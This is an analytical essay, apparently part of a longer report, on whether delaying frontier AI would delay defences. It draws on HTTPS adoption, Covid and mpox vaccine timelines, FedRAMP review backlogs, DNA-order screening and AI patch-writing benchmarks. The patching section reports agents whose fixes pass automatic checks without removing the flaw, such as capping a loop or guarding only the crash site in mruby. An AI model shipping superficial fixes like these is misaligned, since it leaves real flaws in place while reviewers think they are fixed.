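Premise 2 is right for HTTPS until the early 2010s and for two-factor authentication until about 2020. A stronger cipher or a better login code would have protected few more people, because most didn't use the ones already available.

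However, the cause was a lag rather than a capacity limit like that of an overloaded patching team. Most website owners had never started adopting HTTPS; they were not working through a queue of other protocols first. With a lag like this, inventing a protection later would normally delay its use by the same amount of time.

These histories suggest an exception. Much of the steep growth followed decisions by companies and other organisations, and the timing of those decisions may have had little to do with when the defence was invented. If Netscape hadn't released its protocol until 1996, the surveillance scandals would still have come in the 2010s and Let's Encrypt would probably still have opened in 2015, so the later part of the curve would have stayed where it was. Suppose 20% of people have a defence just before such a decision. If the invention comes a year late but the decision doesn't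 move, the loss is at most about 0.2 full-adoption years. If the whole curve moved back a year, the loss would eventually be nearly one.

Post-quantum encryption shows when this exception stops applying. Until 2024, faulty equipment was holding back Chrome's rollout, so a somewhat later design might have done little harm. After that, the protected share of human traffic to Cloudflare rose to half in under two years, and each month without a usable design would have delayed protection for a very large number of people. Delaying frontier AI would do similar harm if it held back a defence that browsers, phones or cloud services were ready to switch on.

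The histories are evidence of long lags and of bottlenecks that a few actors could remove. But those actors may not have been able to remove them much sooner, since GitHub and Google relied on smartphones, and Chrome's latest warning relied on ten years of work by website owners.

HTTPS and two-factor authentication are also examples chosen in hindsight. HTTPS is a natural choice because it succeeded, whereas encrypted email has been available since the early 1990s and hardly anyone uses it. A fairer test would track the adoption of every defence that existed in 1995, including those that no large company found a reason to promote.

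## How long vaccines and drugs take to test, approve and make

A new vaccine or drug has to be tested, approved and manufactured before anybody can choose to use it. If premise 2 is right about biodefence, these stages should delay protection much more than the search for a candidate does.

### The usual ten years

Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, collected data on 605 infectious-disease vaccine candidates in development between 1998 and 2009. Development took an average of 10.7 years from laboratory and animal tests to market, and only about 6% of candidates reached the market.

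| Stage | Average years | Chance of reaching the market from the start of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1.5 | 6–7% |
| Phase 1 (safety and dose, few volunteers) | 2.5 | 17% |
| Phase 2 (immune response, up to hundreds) | 2.9 | 21% |
| Phase 3 (protection, thousands) | 2.6 | 67% |
| Regulator's review | 1.2 | 85% |

Pronker and colleagues describe the 21% as the chance of moving from phase 2 to phase 3. But the figures in that column fit an overall rate of 6% only if each is the chance of reaching the market from its stage. On that reading, about 31% of candidates get through phase 2, the lowest rate of any stage.

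Trials in people took up eight of the 10.7 years, which fits premise 2. However, the 10.7 years only start once a company has something to test in animals. Pronker and colleagues think the real timeline is longer, because their data leave out some of the earlier research.

The average also covers very different development times. According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, the mumps vaccine took four years to develop, the rotavirus vaccine 15 and the chickenpox vaccine 28. The same review cites an analysis in which a third of the candidates that entered phase 1 reached the public, about twice the rate in the table.

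### Moderna's 342 days

The Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. Moderna's contains messenger RNA (mRNA), instructions that a person's cells use to make the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to attack that protein. Moderna designed the vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), starting when Chinese authorities published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020.

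| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking a first batch, preparing the first trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 | 18% |
| Early trials, until phase 3 began | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Phase 3, until Moderna announced the result | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 37% |
| Review, until emergency authorisation | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |

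The dates up to March come from Moderna (2020). Most of the later dates come from Moderna's president, Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*. The start date of phase 3 comes from *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination*.

Designing the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by only two days. This is an extreme case of Amdahl's law, and it seems to support premise 2 very strongly.

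But the design took only two days because much of the discovery was already done. Hoge testified that Moderna had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015. In a shareholder letter, Moderna (2020) said it chose the full spike protein because of two years of research with the NIH, after noticing that the new virus resembled MERS, an earlier coronavirus. Two small changes that keep the spike in its most useful shape also came from MERS research, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*. Moderna had also spent years developing the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and had made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials in the two years before the pandemic. Counting from 2015, research before the virus's sequence was available took up more than four fifths of the time.

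For a virus with well-studied relatives, better AI could save almost no time on the design itself, and delaying that AI would do almost no harm. A delay could do more harm by holding back research on viruses that have not yet caused an epidemic.

### Stages run side by side

Covid-19 vaccine developers overlapped the trial phases that Pronker and colleagues assumed would run one after another. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US government's audit office, examines the federal programme that supported six of the vaccines. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but for Covid-19 it took three weeks. At least half the companies began trials in people before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies at the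 same time or relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. All six companies still tested safety and immune response in a small group before moving to thousands of volunteers.

Companies also manufactured at risk, making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. If the trial fails, they have to throw the doses away, so few companies would do this at scale with their own money. The US government took on much of the risk, and by the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna signed up one manufacturing partner in May and another in June, before its phase 3 trial began. This allowed it to deliver 17.8 million doses in the 13 days between authorisation and the end of the year.

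Much of the speed came from money and organisation. Cutting a six-month review to three weeks and building the production line early did not require a better vaccine. But one company told GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest effective dose, so it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. If half the dose had worked as well, the same bulk material would have been enough for twice as many people.

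### What a trial has to wait for

A phase 3 trial can't end until enough volunteers have caught the disease. In the trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's mRNA vaccine, as *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports, 8 of 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 of 17,511 people in the control group fell ill. The vaccine's efficacy is the proportion by which it reduced the risk:

efficacy = 1 − (8/17,411) / (162/17,511) = 95%

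That result rests on 170 cases among almost 35,000 people. The time needed to collect enough cases depends on how fast the disease is spreading. *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* reports a trial of a nasal spray that was designed to collect 150 cases. The plan assumed that 0.85% of the control group would fall ill within six months, so it called for 32,000 to 40,000 volunteers. Infections then surged, and the trial passed 150 cases before anyone had done the interim analysis planned for 75. If the disease had been ten times rarer than expected, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long.

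An epidemic can also end before a drug trial has enrolled enough patients. In 2014, doctors in the West African Ebola outbreak gave patients ZMapp, an antibody treatment that researchers had tested only in infected primates, according to *The Emergency Response Capacity of Plant-Based Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*. The clinical trial that followed had enrolled only 72 patients when the outbreak faded, too few to establish whether ZMapp worked.

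A more effective vaccine shortens the wait somewhat, because a large effect shows up in fewer cases. Suppose Pfizer's trial had stopped at 17 cases with nearly the same split, one in the vaccine group and 16 in the control group. If the vaccine didn't work, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about once in 7,000 trials. So AI that designed more effective vaccines could also speed up this part of the trial.

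It could not shorten the wait for side effects in the same way. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020) describes FDA guidance that asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after vaccination. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart, so even if every volunteer had enrolled on the first day, the trial would have needed about 90 of the 126 days it took.

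Detecting rare harms takes many people as well as time. If a harm affects a share p of those vaccinated, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The Pfizer trial had about 19,000 people per group and followed them for a median of two months. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack et al., 2020) reports that the trial had a more than 83% chance of detecting a harm that affects one person in 10,000. For a harm that affects one in 100,000, the formula gives only 17%, and a trial would need about 300,000 vaccinated people to raise that to 95%.

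This limit mattered for Pfizer's vaccine. By January 2021, US monitoring had found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses. At that rate, 19,000 people given two doses each would be expected to have 0.4 cases in total. Doctors learned the rate only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

Drug trials can be quicker than vaccine trials, because the participants are already ill and researchers only have to see whether they recover. Gilead's antiviral remdesivir also had a head start. According to the industry federation IFPMA, it was developed during an Ebola outbreak and set aside when other treatments worked better. The FDA authorised it for Covid-19 on 1 May 2020, seven months before any vaccine, after a trial in about 1,000 hospital patients found that those given the drug recovered about four days sooner. The benefit was modest, and a larger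 trial by the World Health Organization (WHO) later found at most a small effect on deaths.

Some researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for an outbreak. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* recommends this approach for eliminating weak candidates earlier. It would be unethical with smallpox or inhaled anthrax, and such trials are too small to detect rare harms.

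### Authorisation in an emergency

When the US health secretary has declared an emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation, which temporarily permits an unapproved product or an unapproved use of an approved one. For Covid-19 vaccines, the agency still required clear evidence of safety and effectiveness from a phase 3 trial. Its main concession was to accept a median of two months of follow-up, whereas a normal licence application typically includes at least six months of safety data from everyone in the trial. GAO reports that most adverse events appear within about six weeks of vaccination, so the shorter follow-up lost less safety information than the difference in length suggests.

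The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine 18 days after the company announced its final result. A regulator's review takes about 15 months on average, according to Pronker and colleagues. The two aren't fully comparable, because a full licence requires more data, but the gap suggests that reviewers are busy with other work for much of an ordinary review. An agency can move its staff to one product in an emergency, but it can't give 50 products that priority at once, so reviewers' time limits how many products it can review quickly.

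Regulators can sometimes skip the efficacy trial, which is the longest stage. At the end of June 2022, the FDA asked manufacturers to update their Covid-19 boosters for the newest Omicron variants, and on 31 August it authorised the new versions. It relied on human trials of earlier versions and animal data for the new ones. Most of those two months went to manufacturing. Skipping the trial worked because the new versions differed only slightly from vaccines that hundreds of millions of people had already received.

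### Approval on evidence from animals

In 2002 the FDA introduced the Animal Rule, which lets it accept evidence of efficacy from animals when a phase 3 trial would be unethical or impossible. The developer must explain how the product prevents the harm and normally show an effect in more than one species. The effect must be one that matters in people, such as survival, and the data must be good enough to choose a human dose. The developer must still run safety trials in people.

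The rule removes the wait for human cases, but Aebersold (2011), in *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*, counted only two drugs approved under it in its first nine years, despite what he calls massive federal investment.

Three products show how much the times varied:

- Pyridostigmine, which protects against the nerve agent soman, won approval in February 2003, less than a year after the rule. But doctors had used it for a muscle disease since the 1950s, and the US military had already given it to troops in the 1991 Gulf War.
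- Raxibacumab, an antibody against anthrax toxin, was the first new drug to pass, according to *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*. Its developer announced it in 2003 and the FDA approved it in December 2012, more than nine years later.
- BioThrax, an anthrax vaccine, already had a licence from the 1970s. Beasley, Brasel and Comer (2016), in *First vaccine approval under the FDA Animal Rule*, report that it gained a new use under the rule in November 2015. That use was for people who have already been exposed.

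Raxibacumab took almost as long as an average vaccine. Laboratories have to develop an animal version of the disease that resembles the human one and infect the animals in high-containment facilities, which are scarce. One Covid-19 vaccine company told GAO that it could not run efficacy studies to the usual laboratory standard because it lacked the resources to do so at the required containment level. The Animal Rule may therefore replace a delay with a limit on laboratory capacity, although two approvals in nine years could also mean there were few good candidates.

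Anthrax is a misleading case in Pronker and colleagues' data for the same reason. No one can run an ordinary phase 3 trial of protection against anthrax, yet Pronker and colleagues count the fact that none of the anthrax vaccines moved from phase 2 to phase 3 as confirmation of a bottleneck between those phases.

A countermeasure can also be available without approval, so a delay doesn't always leave people unprotected. Aebersold notes that the US national stockpile held several investigational drugs for use if needed.

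### Making enough doses

After authorisation, vaccine supply depended on how fast factories could make doses. The US programme aimed for 300 million doses, with the first doses available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million.

Before the pandemic, most vaccine factories were already running at full capacity. *Developing Vaccines for SARS-CoV-2 and Future Epidemics and Pandemics* explains that companies build only enough capacity for their existing and planned products, so responding to an outbreak takes staff and equipment away from other work. Supplies also ran short, and one factory told GAO that it waited four to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. The Department of Defense lent 16 of its people to two sites for quality control.

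Moderna's experience shows that a routine manufacturing step can become the main limit on vaccine production. In February 2021, Hoge said that filling vials was one of the recent limits. The company proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial instead of ten, which could get up to 50% more vaccine out of the same filling line without changing the science behind the vaccine.

Other aspects of vaccine design did affect capacity. Janssen's vaccine needed one dose instead of two, so the same number of doses could vaccinate twice as many people. It also kept for at least three months in an ordinary refrigerator, compared with five days for Pfizer's. Like the freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, it was an invention that made later stages easier, which weakens any argument that treats invention and the later stages as separate.

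Poorer countries waited longest for Covid-19 vaccines. Americans began receiving them on 14 December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing the vaccines, made its first delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February 2021. By the end of that year, roughly three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Richer governments had ordered early, and India, which made most of COVAX's early supply, held back exports for much of the year to vaccinate its own people. Making more doses would have helped people in poor countries far more than developing another vaccine of the same kind.

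### What a late candidate would cost

Trials mostly add a fixed delay, so a candidate that starts a month late normally finishes a month late. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* reports results for five Covid-19 trials that overlapped and enrolled about 149,000 volunteers in total.

Moderna planned to deliver 100 million vaccine doses to the US government by the end of March 2021 and a total of 300 million by the end of July, or about 50 million a month between those dates. If the design had been finished a month later and every later step had also moved back a month, the country would have had about 50 million fewer Moderna doses at any point in that period, enough for 25 million people.

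A month's delay in the trial would have done less harm than a month's delay in the design. Factories manufacturing at risk could have kept making doses during a longer trial and released the larger stock on authorisation, but they couldn't have started until the vaccine was designed.

A candidate that arrives a few months late can lose much more time than that, though, because it can no longer be tested under the same conditions. Later developers compete for volunteers, and people in a control group leave when they can get a vaccine elsewhere. *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition* describes a 2021 trial in young adults that required 2,565 person-years of follow-up but had 214 after participants got vaccinated elsewhere and the trial stopped early.

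At a full factory, the harm from delaying a vaccine depends on what it would have replaced. If every line is already filling a vaccine that works, a second one of equal quality can only take its place, so delaying the second does almost no harm. But if the second needs only half as much material to protect each person, the delay could lose a great many doses.

### When nobody has a good candidate

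HIV is the clearest case against premise 2. It accounted for 13% of the vaccine candidates in Pronker and colleagues' data, second only to pandemic influenza. HIV candidates took an average of 17 years to get through preclinical tests and three phases of trials, and none reached regulatory review. There is still no licensed HIV vaccine, so faster review or more factories would not protect anyone from HIV.

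*Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, a study of the cost of developing new products, has a separate category for such "unprecedented" vaccines, which include those for HIV and tuberculosis. Its assumptions for each phase give these totals:

| Type of vaccine | Years from animal tests to the end of phase 3 | Success in phase 2 | Candidates needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
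| Simple | 9.5 | 46% | 11 |
| Complex | 12.5 | 22% | 35 |
| Unprecedented | 12.5 | 5% | about 240 |

Complex and unprecedented vaccines take equally long to test, but unprecedented ones need seven times as many candidates for each success. If AI could raise their phase 2 success rate from 5% to 22%, the same number of trials would produce more than four times as many vaccines, even if each trial took just as long. Timelines like Moderna's can't show this benefit because each covers only a candidate that succeeded.

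It is less certain whether AI could do so. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is very good at evading the immune system, and *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa* adds that animals mimic the human disease less well than they do for Ebola. Researchers often don't know which immune response a vaccine should produce. If they need trials in people to find out, discovery itself has to wait for that slow stage. Malaria was also in the unprecedented category, and the first malaria vaccine that the WHO recommended for wide use in children, in 2021, had been in development for more than 30 years.

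A new or engineered pathogen could be more like the coronavirus or more like HIV. If it belonged to a family that researchers had already studied, they might have a vaccine design within days using today's tools, and delaying frontier AI would make little difference to when doses arrived. If nobody knew how to protect people against it, each month without a workable design would delay the start of trials by a month.

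## Procurement and uptake by institutions

Hospitals and ministries still have to work a licensed vaccine or an effective security product into their operations. They first have to budget for it, and US federal agencies start preparing their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. A public body then usually writes a specification, invites competing offers and gives losing bidders a chance to object. Its security staff or clinicians check that the product is safe to use there, technicians connect it to existing systems, and users need training. The institution then has to renew contracts, replace old stock and install updates for as long as it relies on the product.

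A yearly budget deadline can turn a short delay into a long one. Suppose a product is equally likely to come out at any time of year. If its release slips by three months, there is a one-in-four chance that it misses a deadline and is bought a year later, and a three-in-four chance that the slip makes no difference. On average, the purchase is delayed by three months, the same as the release.

### Security clearance for cloud services

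A company that wants to sell a cloud service to US federal agencies normally goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks the service's security. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), the traditional route required hundreds or thousands of pages of documents, an outside assessor, and an agency willing to sponsor the service by granting the first authorisation. FedRAMP started its own final review only after that.

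In late 2024, that final review took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). The whole route took two to three years for a company that could find a sponsor. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the fiscal year. At that rate, the last in line would have waited about 22 months.

By September 2025 FedRAMP's average review took less than 30 days and its backlog was gone. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026) quotes the programme's director, Pete Waterman, on how this happened. FedRAMP had more than 80 staff, but fewer than 20 worked on assessments, so it moved almost everyone to that job. It completed 131 authorisations by the traditional route in the fiscal year, despite having its smallest staff and budget in more than ten years. The reviewers' task also became easier,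 because FedRAMP's board let them concentrate on giving agencies enough information to judge a risk instead of trying to remove every risk themselves. Some of the work may therefore have moved to the agencies.

GSA (2025), the agency that houses FedRAMP, credited the improvement to a new, more automated process called FedRAMP 20x. But only four services had come through 20x by then, compared with more than 100 through the old process, so 20x can't explain much of the improvement.

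The final review had limited capacity and a long backlog, so a pause in new submissions would have done agencies little harm. For example, a security service that joined the queue in January 2024 and waited 15 months would have been cleared in April 2025. A rival that joined in July 2025, 18 months after the first, could have been cleared that August, only four months after the first was cleared.

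FedRAMP's replacement process, 20x, has been slow to arrive. FedRAMP announced it in March 2025. Companies submit evidence that they meet a set of security indicators and no longer need a sponsor. FedRAMP expected to open the process to everyone by March 2026 but did so only that summer. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the first certification under the finished rules came more than 17 months after the announcement. By November 2026, seven products had an entry-level certificate and one had the equivalent of the old "moderate" level, the most common kind. Nearly 100 more had started the process.

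FedRAMP certification doesn't require agencies to use a service. As of May 2026, according to FedTech, most agencies had not yet reviewed a FedRAMP 20x package, and many weren't sure what to do with one. FedRAMP says that agencies widely use the products from its pilot, but it also said on its blog that it lacks the data to show this.

Updates also needed approval. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that approving a significant change to a service already in use took four to 12 months. A provider could therefore give private customers a better defence months before its government customers got it. FedRAMP has begun to let providers notify agencies of such changes instead of asking permission. Providers also need to keep their security email addresses working. When FedRAMP (2026) tested these contacts in July, ten of 662 services did not answer, despite several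 reminders.

### The mpox vaccine in 2022

Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, is a painful and occasionally fatal disease caused by a relative of the smallpox virus. The vaccine Jynneos protects against both mpox and smallpox. The FDA licensed it in September 2019 and the US government bought 1.4 million vials in 2020, according to *U.S. MPV Vaccine Supply Strategy* (2023). But the national stockpile had only 2,400 vials on hand when the first US case of a global outbreak appeared in May 2022, according to ASPR, the health department office in charge of the stockpile. That was enough for 1,200 people at two doses each.

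The country had once owned far more doses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, which summarised reporting by the New York Times, about 28 million doses had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, and officials repeatedly chose not to replace them. They preferred to fund a freeze-dried version that would keep longer, and this helped leave the stockpile without enough of the existing version. In 2022 the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, still hoped to get the freeze-dried version approved in 2024, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

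Most of the vaccine that the government did own was in Denmark. In mid-July, *U.S. regulators clear way for more monkeypox vaccine shipments* (Perrone, 2022) reported that more than 1.1 million finished doses were at Bavarian Nordic's site there. The FDA had only just finished inspecting the plant. Earlier shipments had come from a separate, already cleared facility, but 786,000 doses came from a new one and had to wait for certification later that month (Medical Xpress, 2022).

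Beyond those doses, the vaccine was mainly in bulk and still had to be put into vials. Health Policy Watch reported that this was true of about 15 million of the world's roughly 16 million doses. Bavarian Nordic had also shut its bulk plant until the third quarter of the year. In August, the US health department (HHS, 2022) announced that an American contractor would fill 2.5 million of the 5.5 million vials the department had on order, and that it expected this to double filling capacity.

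GAO's *Mpox Response Highlights Need for HHS to Address Recurring Challenges* (2024) gives the dates of the government's actions alongside daily case numbers:

| Date | Event | US cases that day |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2022 | First case confirmed | 2 |
| 22 May | First vaccine leaves the stockpile | 1 |
| 10 June | Order for 500,000 vials | 24 |
| 1 July | Order for 2.5 million vials | 137 |
| 15 July | Order for 2.5 million more | 353 |
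| 1 August | Highest daily count | 641 |
| 9 August | FDA allows a smaller dose | 415 |
| 31 January 2023 | Emergency ends | 5 |

The slow start reflected officials' plans for the vaccine as well as logistics. ASPR says that when there were only 35 known cases, it asked for 372,000 vials from the reserves in Denmark, which was more than it needed for its plan at the time, to vaccinate people around each case. Officials also told GAO that the delay was partly due to their having meant the small stock for a bioterrorist attack or for certain people at high risk.

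The smaller dose helped because one vial could serve up to five people. An injection into the skin takes 0.1 ml, compared with 0.5 ml for one beneath it. But injecting into the skin requires particular needles and syringes, and several local health departments told GAO that the vials had arrived without them.

Faster vaccine delivery might have prevented many infections in the 2022 mpox outbreak, but only if it had been much faster. *Modeling the 2022 Mpox Outbreak with a Mechanistic Network Model* (Crenshaw and Onnela, 2025) simulates 10,000 men who have sex with men, the group in which most cases occurred. With no response, 16% caught mpox within 250 days. If men halved their chance of having a one-time partner from day 70, the share fell to 11.3%. Adding vaccination at the pace of the real campaign left it at 11.3%. Starting vaccination a year before the outbreak cut it to 5.5%.

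That last result assumes that men would have come forward for a vaccine against a disease that almost nobody around them had. Even in January 2023, after months of publicity, only about 23% of these men had received a first dose. By August 2023, health departments and clinics had reported giving 1.26 million doses, while the government had ordered 5.5 million extra vials. By then, low demand rather than short supply was probably limiting vaccination.

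### Project BioShield

In 2007, the United States ordered 20 million doses of what became Jynneos, 12 years before the FDA licensed the vaccine. It bought them through Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004 with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. Few others would buy protection against anthrax or smallpox, so BioShield promised companies a buyer and could sign contracts years before approval. Public Citizen's *Mpox Vaccine Access* (2024) puts total US funding for Bavarian Nordic, the vaccine's maker, at more than $2.3 billion, which covered development, licensing and purchases.

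BioShield's first big contract failed. In November 2004 the government agreed to pay a small company called VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable in storage and missed a deadline for starting a trial. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006 without having received a dose.

Premise 2 is wrong about VaxGen. The money and the buyer were ready, but the programme lacked a vaccine that worked reliably. The premise fits Jynneos better, because the government had a good vaccine and then let its stock run out. Keeping 28 million doses in stock, each with a three-year life, would have meant replacing more than nine million a year. A longer-lasting vaccine would have made that much cheaper, so even this problem was partly one of invention.

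### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from manufacturers. To stop someone from obtaining parts of a dangerous organism, a manufacturer can compare each order with known hazardous sequences and check who the customer is. The US government recommended both checks in 2010. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do them voluntarily, and the group has estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity. The remaining share matters more than its size suggests, because customers can choose a supplier outside the group.

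Updating the screening software is easier than persuading a company to start screening. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations published a paper in *Science* describing an update that makes the software better at recognising hazardous proteins redesigned by AI. They had worked on it privately with the software's developers, who distributed it before the paper appeared. Since a few developers supply many DNA companies, an update can reach those companies quickly. But the release date doesn't show how many companies installed the update, and the update has no effect at companies that don't screen.

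Rules could reach those companies, but rulemaking has been slow and unsteady. A US framework published in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, starting in spring 2025. A May 2025 presidential order called for a revised framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

### Why institutions buy too little

A company that screens DNA orders pays for software and staff and may lose impatient customers, but it has no dealings with most of the people it protects. Federal agencies had a similar problem with FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. The agency that sponsored a service bore the cost of the first authorisation, and other agencies could then reuse the work. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the services they used.

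Successful prevention is also hard to see. Suppose a stockpile costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm in an outbreak that has a 5% chance of happening each year. On average it prevents $50 million of harm a year, five times what it costs. But there is a 60% chance of no outbreak in ten years, in which case the stock will expire unused and the official who paid for it will have no visible benefit to point to.

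Funding tends to arrive after a crisis has made the need obvious. The government ordered almost four times as many vials of Jynneos after May 2022 as it had bought in 2020. According to GAO, the first federal awards for the mpox response came on 16 December 2022, four months after the peak. On 31 January 2023, the day the emergency ended, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention awarded $33.7 million to 53 jurisdictions. Crisis funding also runs out. FedRAMP supplemented its budget with pandemic relief funds and spent the last of them just when it most needed to grow.

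Institutions can also be slow to learn from a crisis. GAO had made more than 150 recommendations to the health department about leading the response to emergencies, and 86 were still open in December 2023. HSToday reports that GAO also found the department did not complete its annual reviews of the stockpile for fiscal years 2020 to 2022 and based purchases on earlier reviews.

Some decisions not to buy are reasonable. Officials who declined to replace 28 million vaccine doses had other threats to pay for and expected a longer-lasting vaccine. They were preparing for a smallpox attack, which never came, rather than for mpox.

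### Slow purchases and purchases nobody starts

A cloud service in FedRAMP's queue would eventually have been approved, but the smallpox stockpile would have stayed depleted until officials decided to refill it. The two situations can look alike from outside for years, because few people have the defence in either case. One way to tell them apart is to check whether anyone has applied, set aside money or signed a contract. If someone has, waiting may be enough, but otherwise somebody has to change their mind first.

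Delaying the invention of a defence delays protection if an institution is slow to buy it, but does no harm while the institution is refusing to buy it at all. Such refusals often end suddenly in a crisis, when it matters a great deal whether the defence already exists.

If every step in the development of Jynneos had come a year later, the FDA would still have licensed it 20 months before the 2022 mpox outbreak. The harm from that delay would have depended on the 1.4 million vials bought in 2020, since a later order might not have been ready by the summer of 2022. If development had run four years later, the United States would have met the outbreak with an unlicensed vaccine and perhaps no finished stock in Denmark to send for. The first vials left the stockpile four days after the first confirmed case only because the vaccine had been developed and bought years earlier for smallpox.

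## Whether AI can remove the bottlenecks itself

Premise 3 is that more capable AI would do little to speed up the downstream stages. A delay to frontier AI does harm at one of these stages only if AI can speed the stage up and doing so takes better models than defenders already have. If no AI could make it safe to interrupt a hospital scanner, waiting longer for a new model does not harm the hospital in this respect. If a model from 2025 could already test the hospital's patches overnight, the hospital can keep using it during the delay.

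Most of the evidence concerns software, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools.

### Writing the patch

From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for programs that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real projects. Seven teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them.

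Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, outside the contest. It wrote 53 patches that passed every automatic check, and experts judged 33 of them correct. The model cost about $120 to run, and the work also took one person-week. AI could therefore already write patches cheaply in 2025, but checking whether they were correct was still costly.

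Companies have since used such agents on a much larger scale. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues. SecurityWeek reports that human reviewers have confirmed more than 70,000 fixes by OpenAI's Codex Security since March 2026. The finance company Ramp fixed about 100 issues in six days by having agents write patches and people review them, according to an OpenAI guide.

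None of these figures shows how long the same fixes would have taken without AI. In the public records that Lbath and colleagues examined, the usual time from report to fix hardly changed in 2026. Either few vendors in those records used the new tools, or writing the patch had never taken much of that time.

### Checking that the patch is right

A program can check that the patched software still builds, that the input which used to crash it no longer does, and that the project's own tests pass. A wrong patch can pass all three checks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents stopped an endless loop by capping the number of iterations instead of removing its cause. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

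Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how much the result depends on the check. They gave 11 agents 213 flaws in programs written in C and C++. In each case the mistake lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent had to trace the cause. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the code, because on an earlier benchmark a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' own, which the models had probably seen in training. The three best agents scored as follows:

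| What the patch has to do | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Stop the original input from crashing the program | over 97% |
| Also stop other inputs that trigger the same flaw | 75–82% |
| Also leave the program's normal behaviour intact | about half |

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, shows how a patch can pass the first check and fail the others. When a command has 15 arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes left them separate, and the part of mruby that runs the program then read one of them as if it were the list. The developers corrected the constant. An AI agent instead added a test at the point of the crash. Similar commands could still crash, and if the first argument happened to be a list, the program kept running and gave a wrong answer.

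Shen and colleagues chose difficult cases, so agents probably succeed on more than half of ordinary flaws. People also write faulty fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 4,080 security fixes, all from before language models, in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. The more accurate systems in DARPA's final got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, but that includes patches that removed the flaw and damaged something else.

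AI can do some of the checking. On a benchmark of real flaws, a language model acting as judge agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 80 are right. If the judge is equally reliable on good and bad patches, it would accept 68 good ones and three bad ones, and reject the other 29. If people read only the rejected patches, they do less than a third of the reviewing, and about 4% of the patches that skip human review are wrong. This assumes that the judge and the agent make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on similar models.

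The best result from real use is in OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which describes how the company fixes its own systems. Agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI undid only 0.53% of the fixes. Lbath and colleagues treat this as expert-level performance, but the figure is better evidence that the fixes were harmless than that they worked. A company usually undoes a fix because it broke something, and a patch that hid a crash without removing its cause might go unnoticed. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of fixes, and its staff still review the consequential ones.

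### What a fix costs once the patch exists

Sistany argues that none of this removes the laborious steps, such as testing for breakages, backporting and customers' upgrades. Success rates above 80% have been reported for research systems, but only on flaws that somebody has already located and can reproduce, which were already the easiest to fix.

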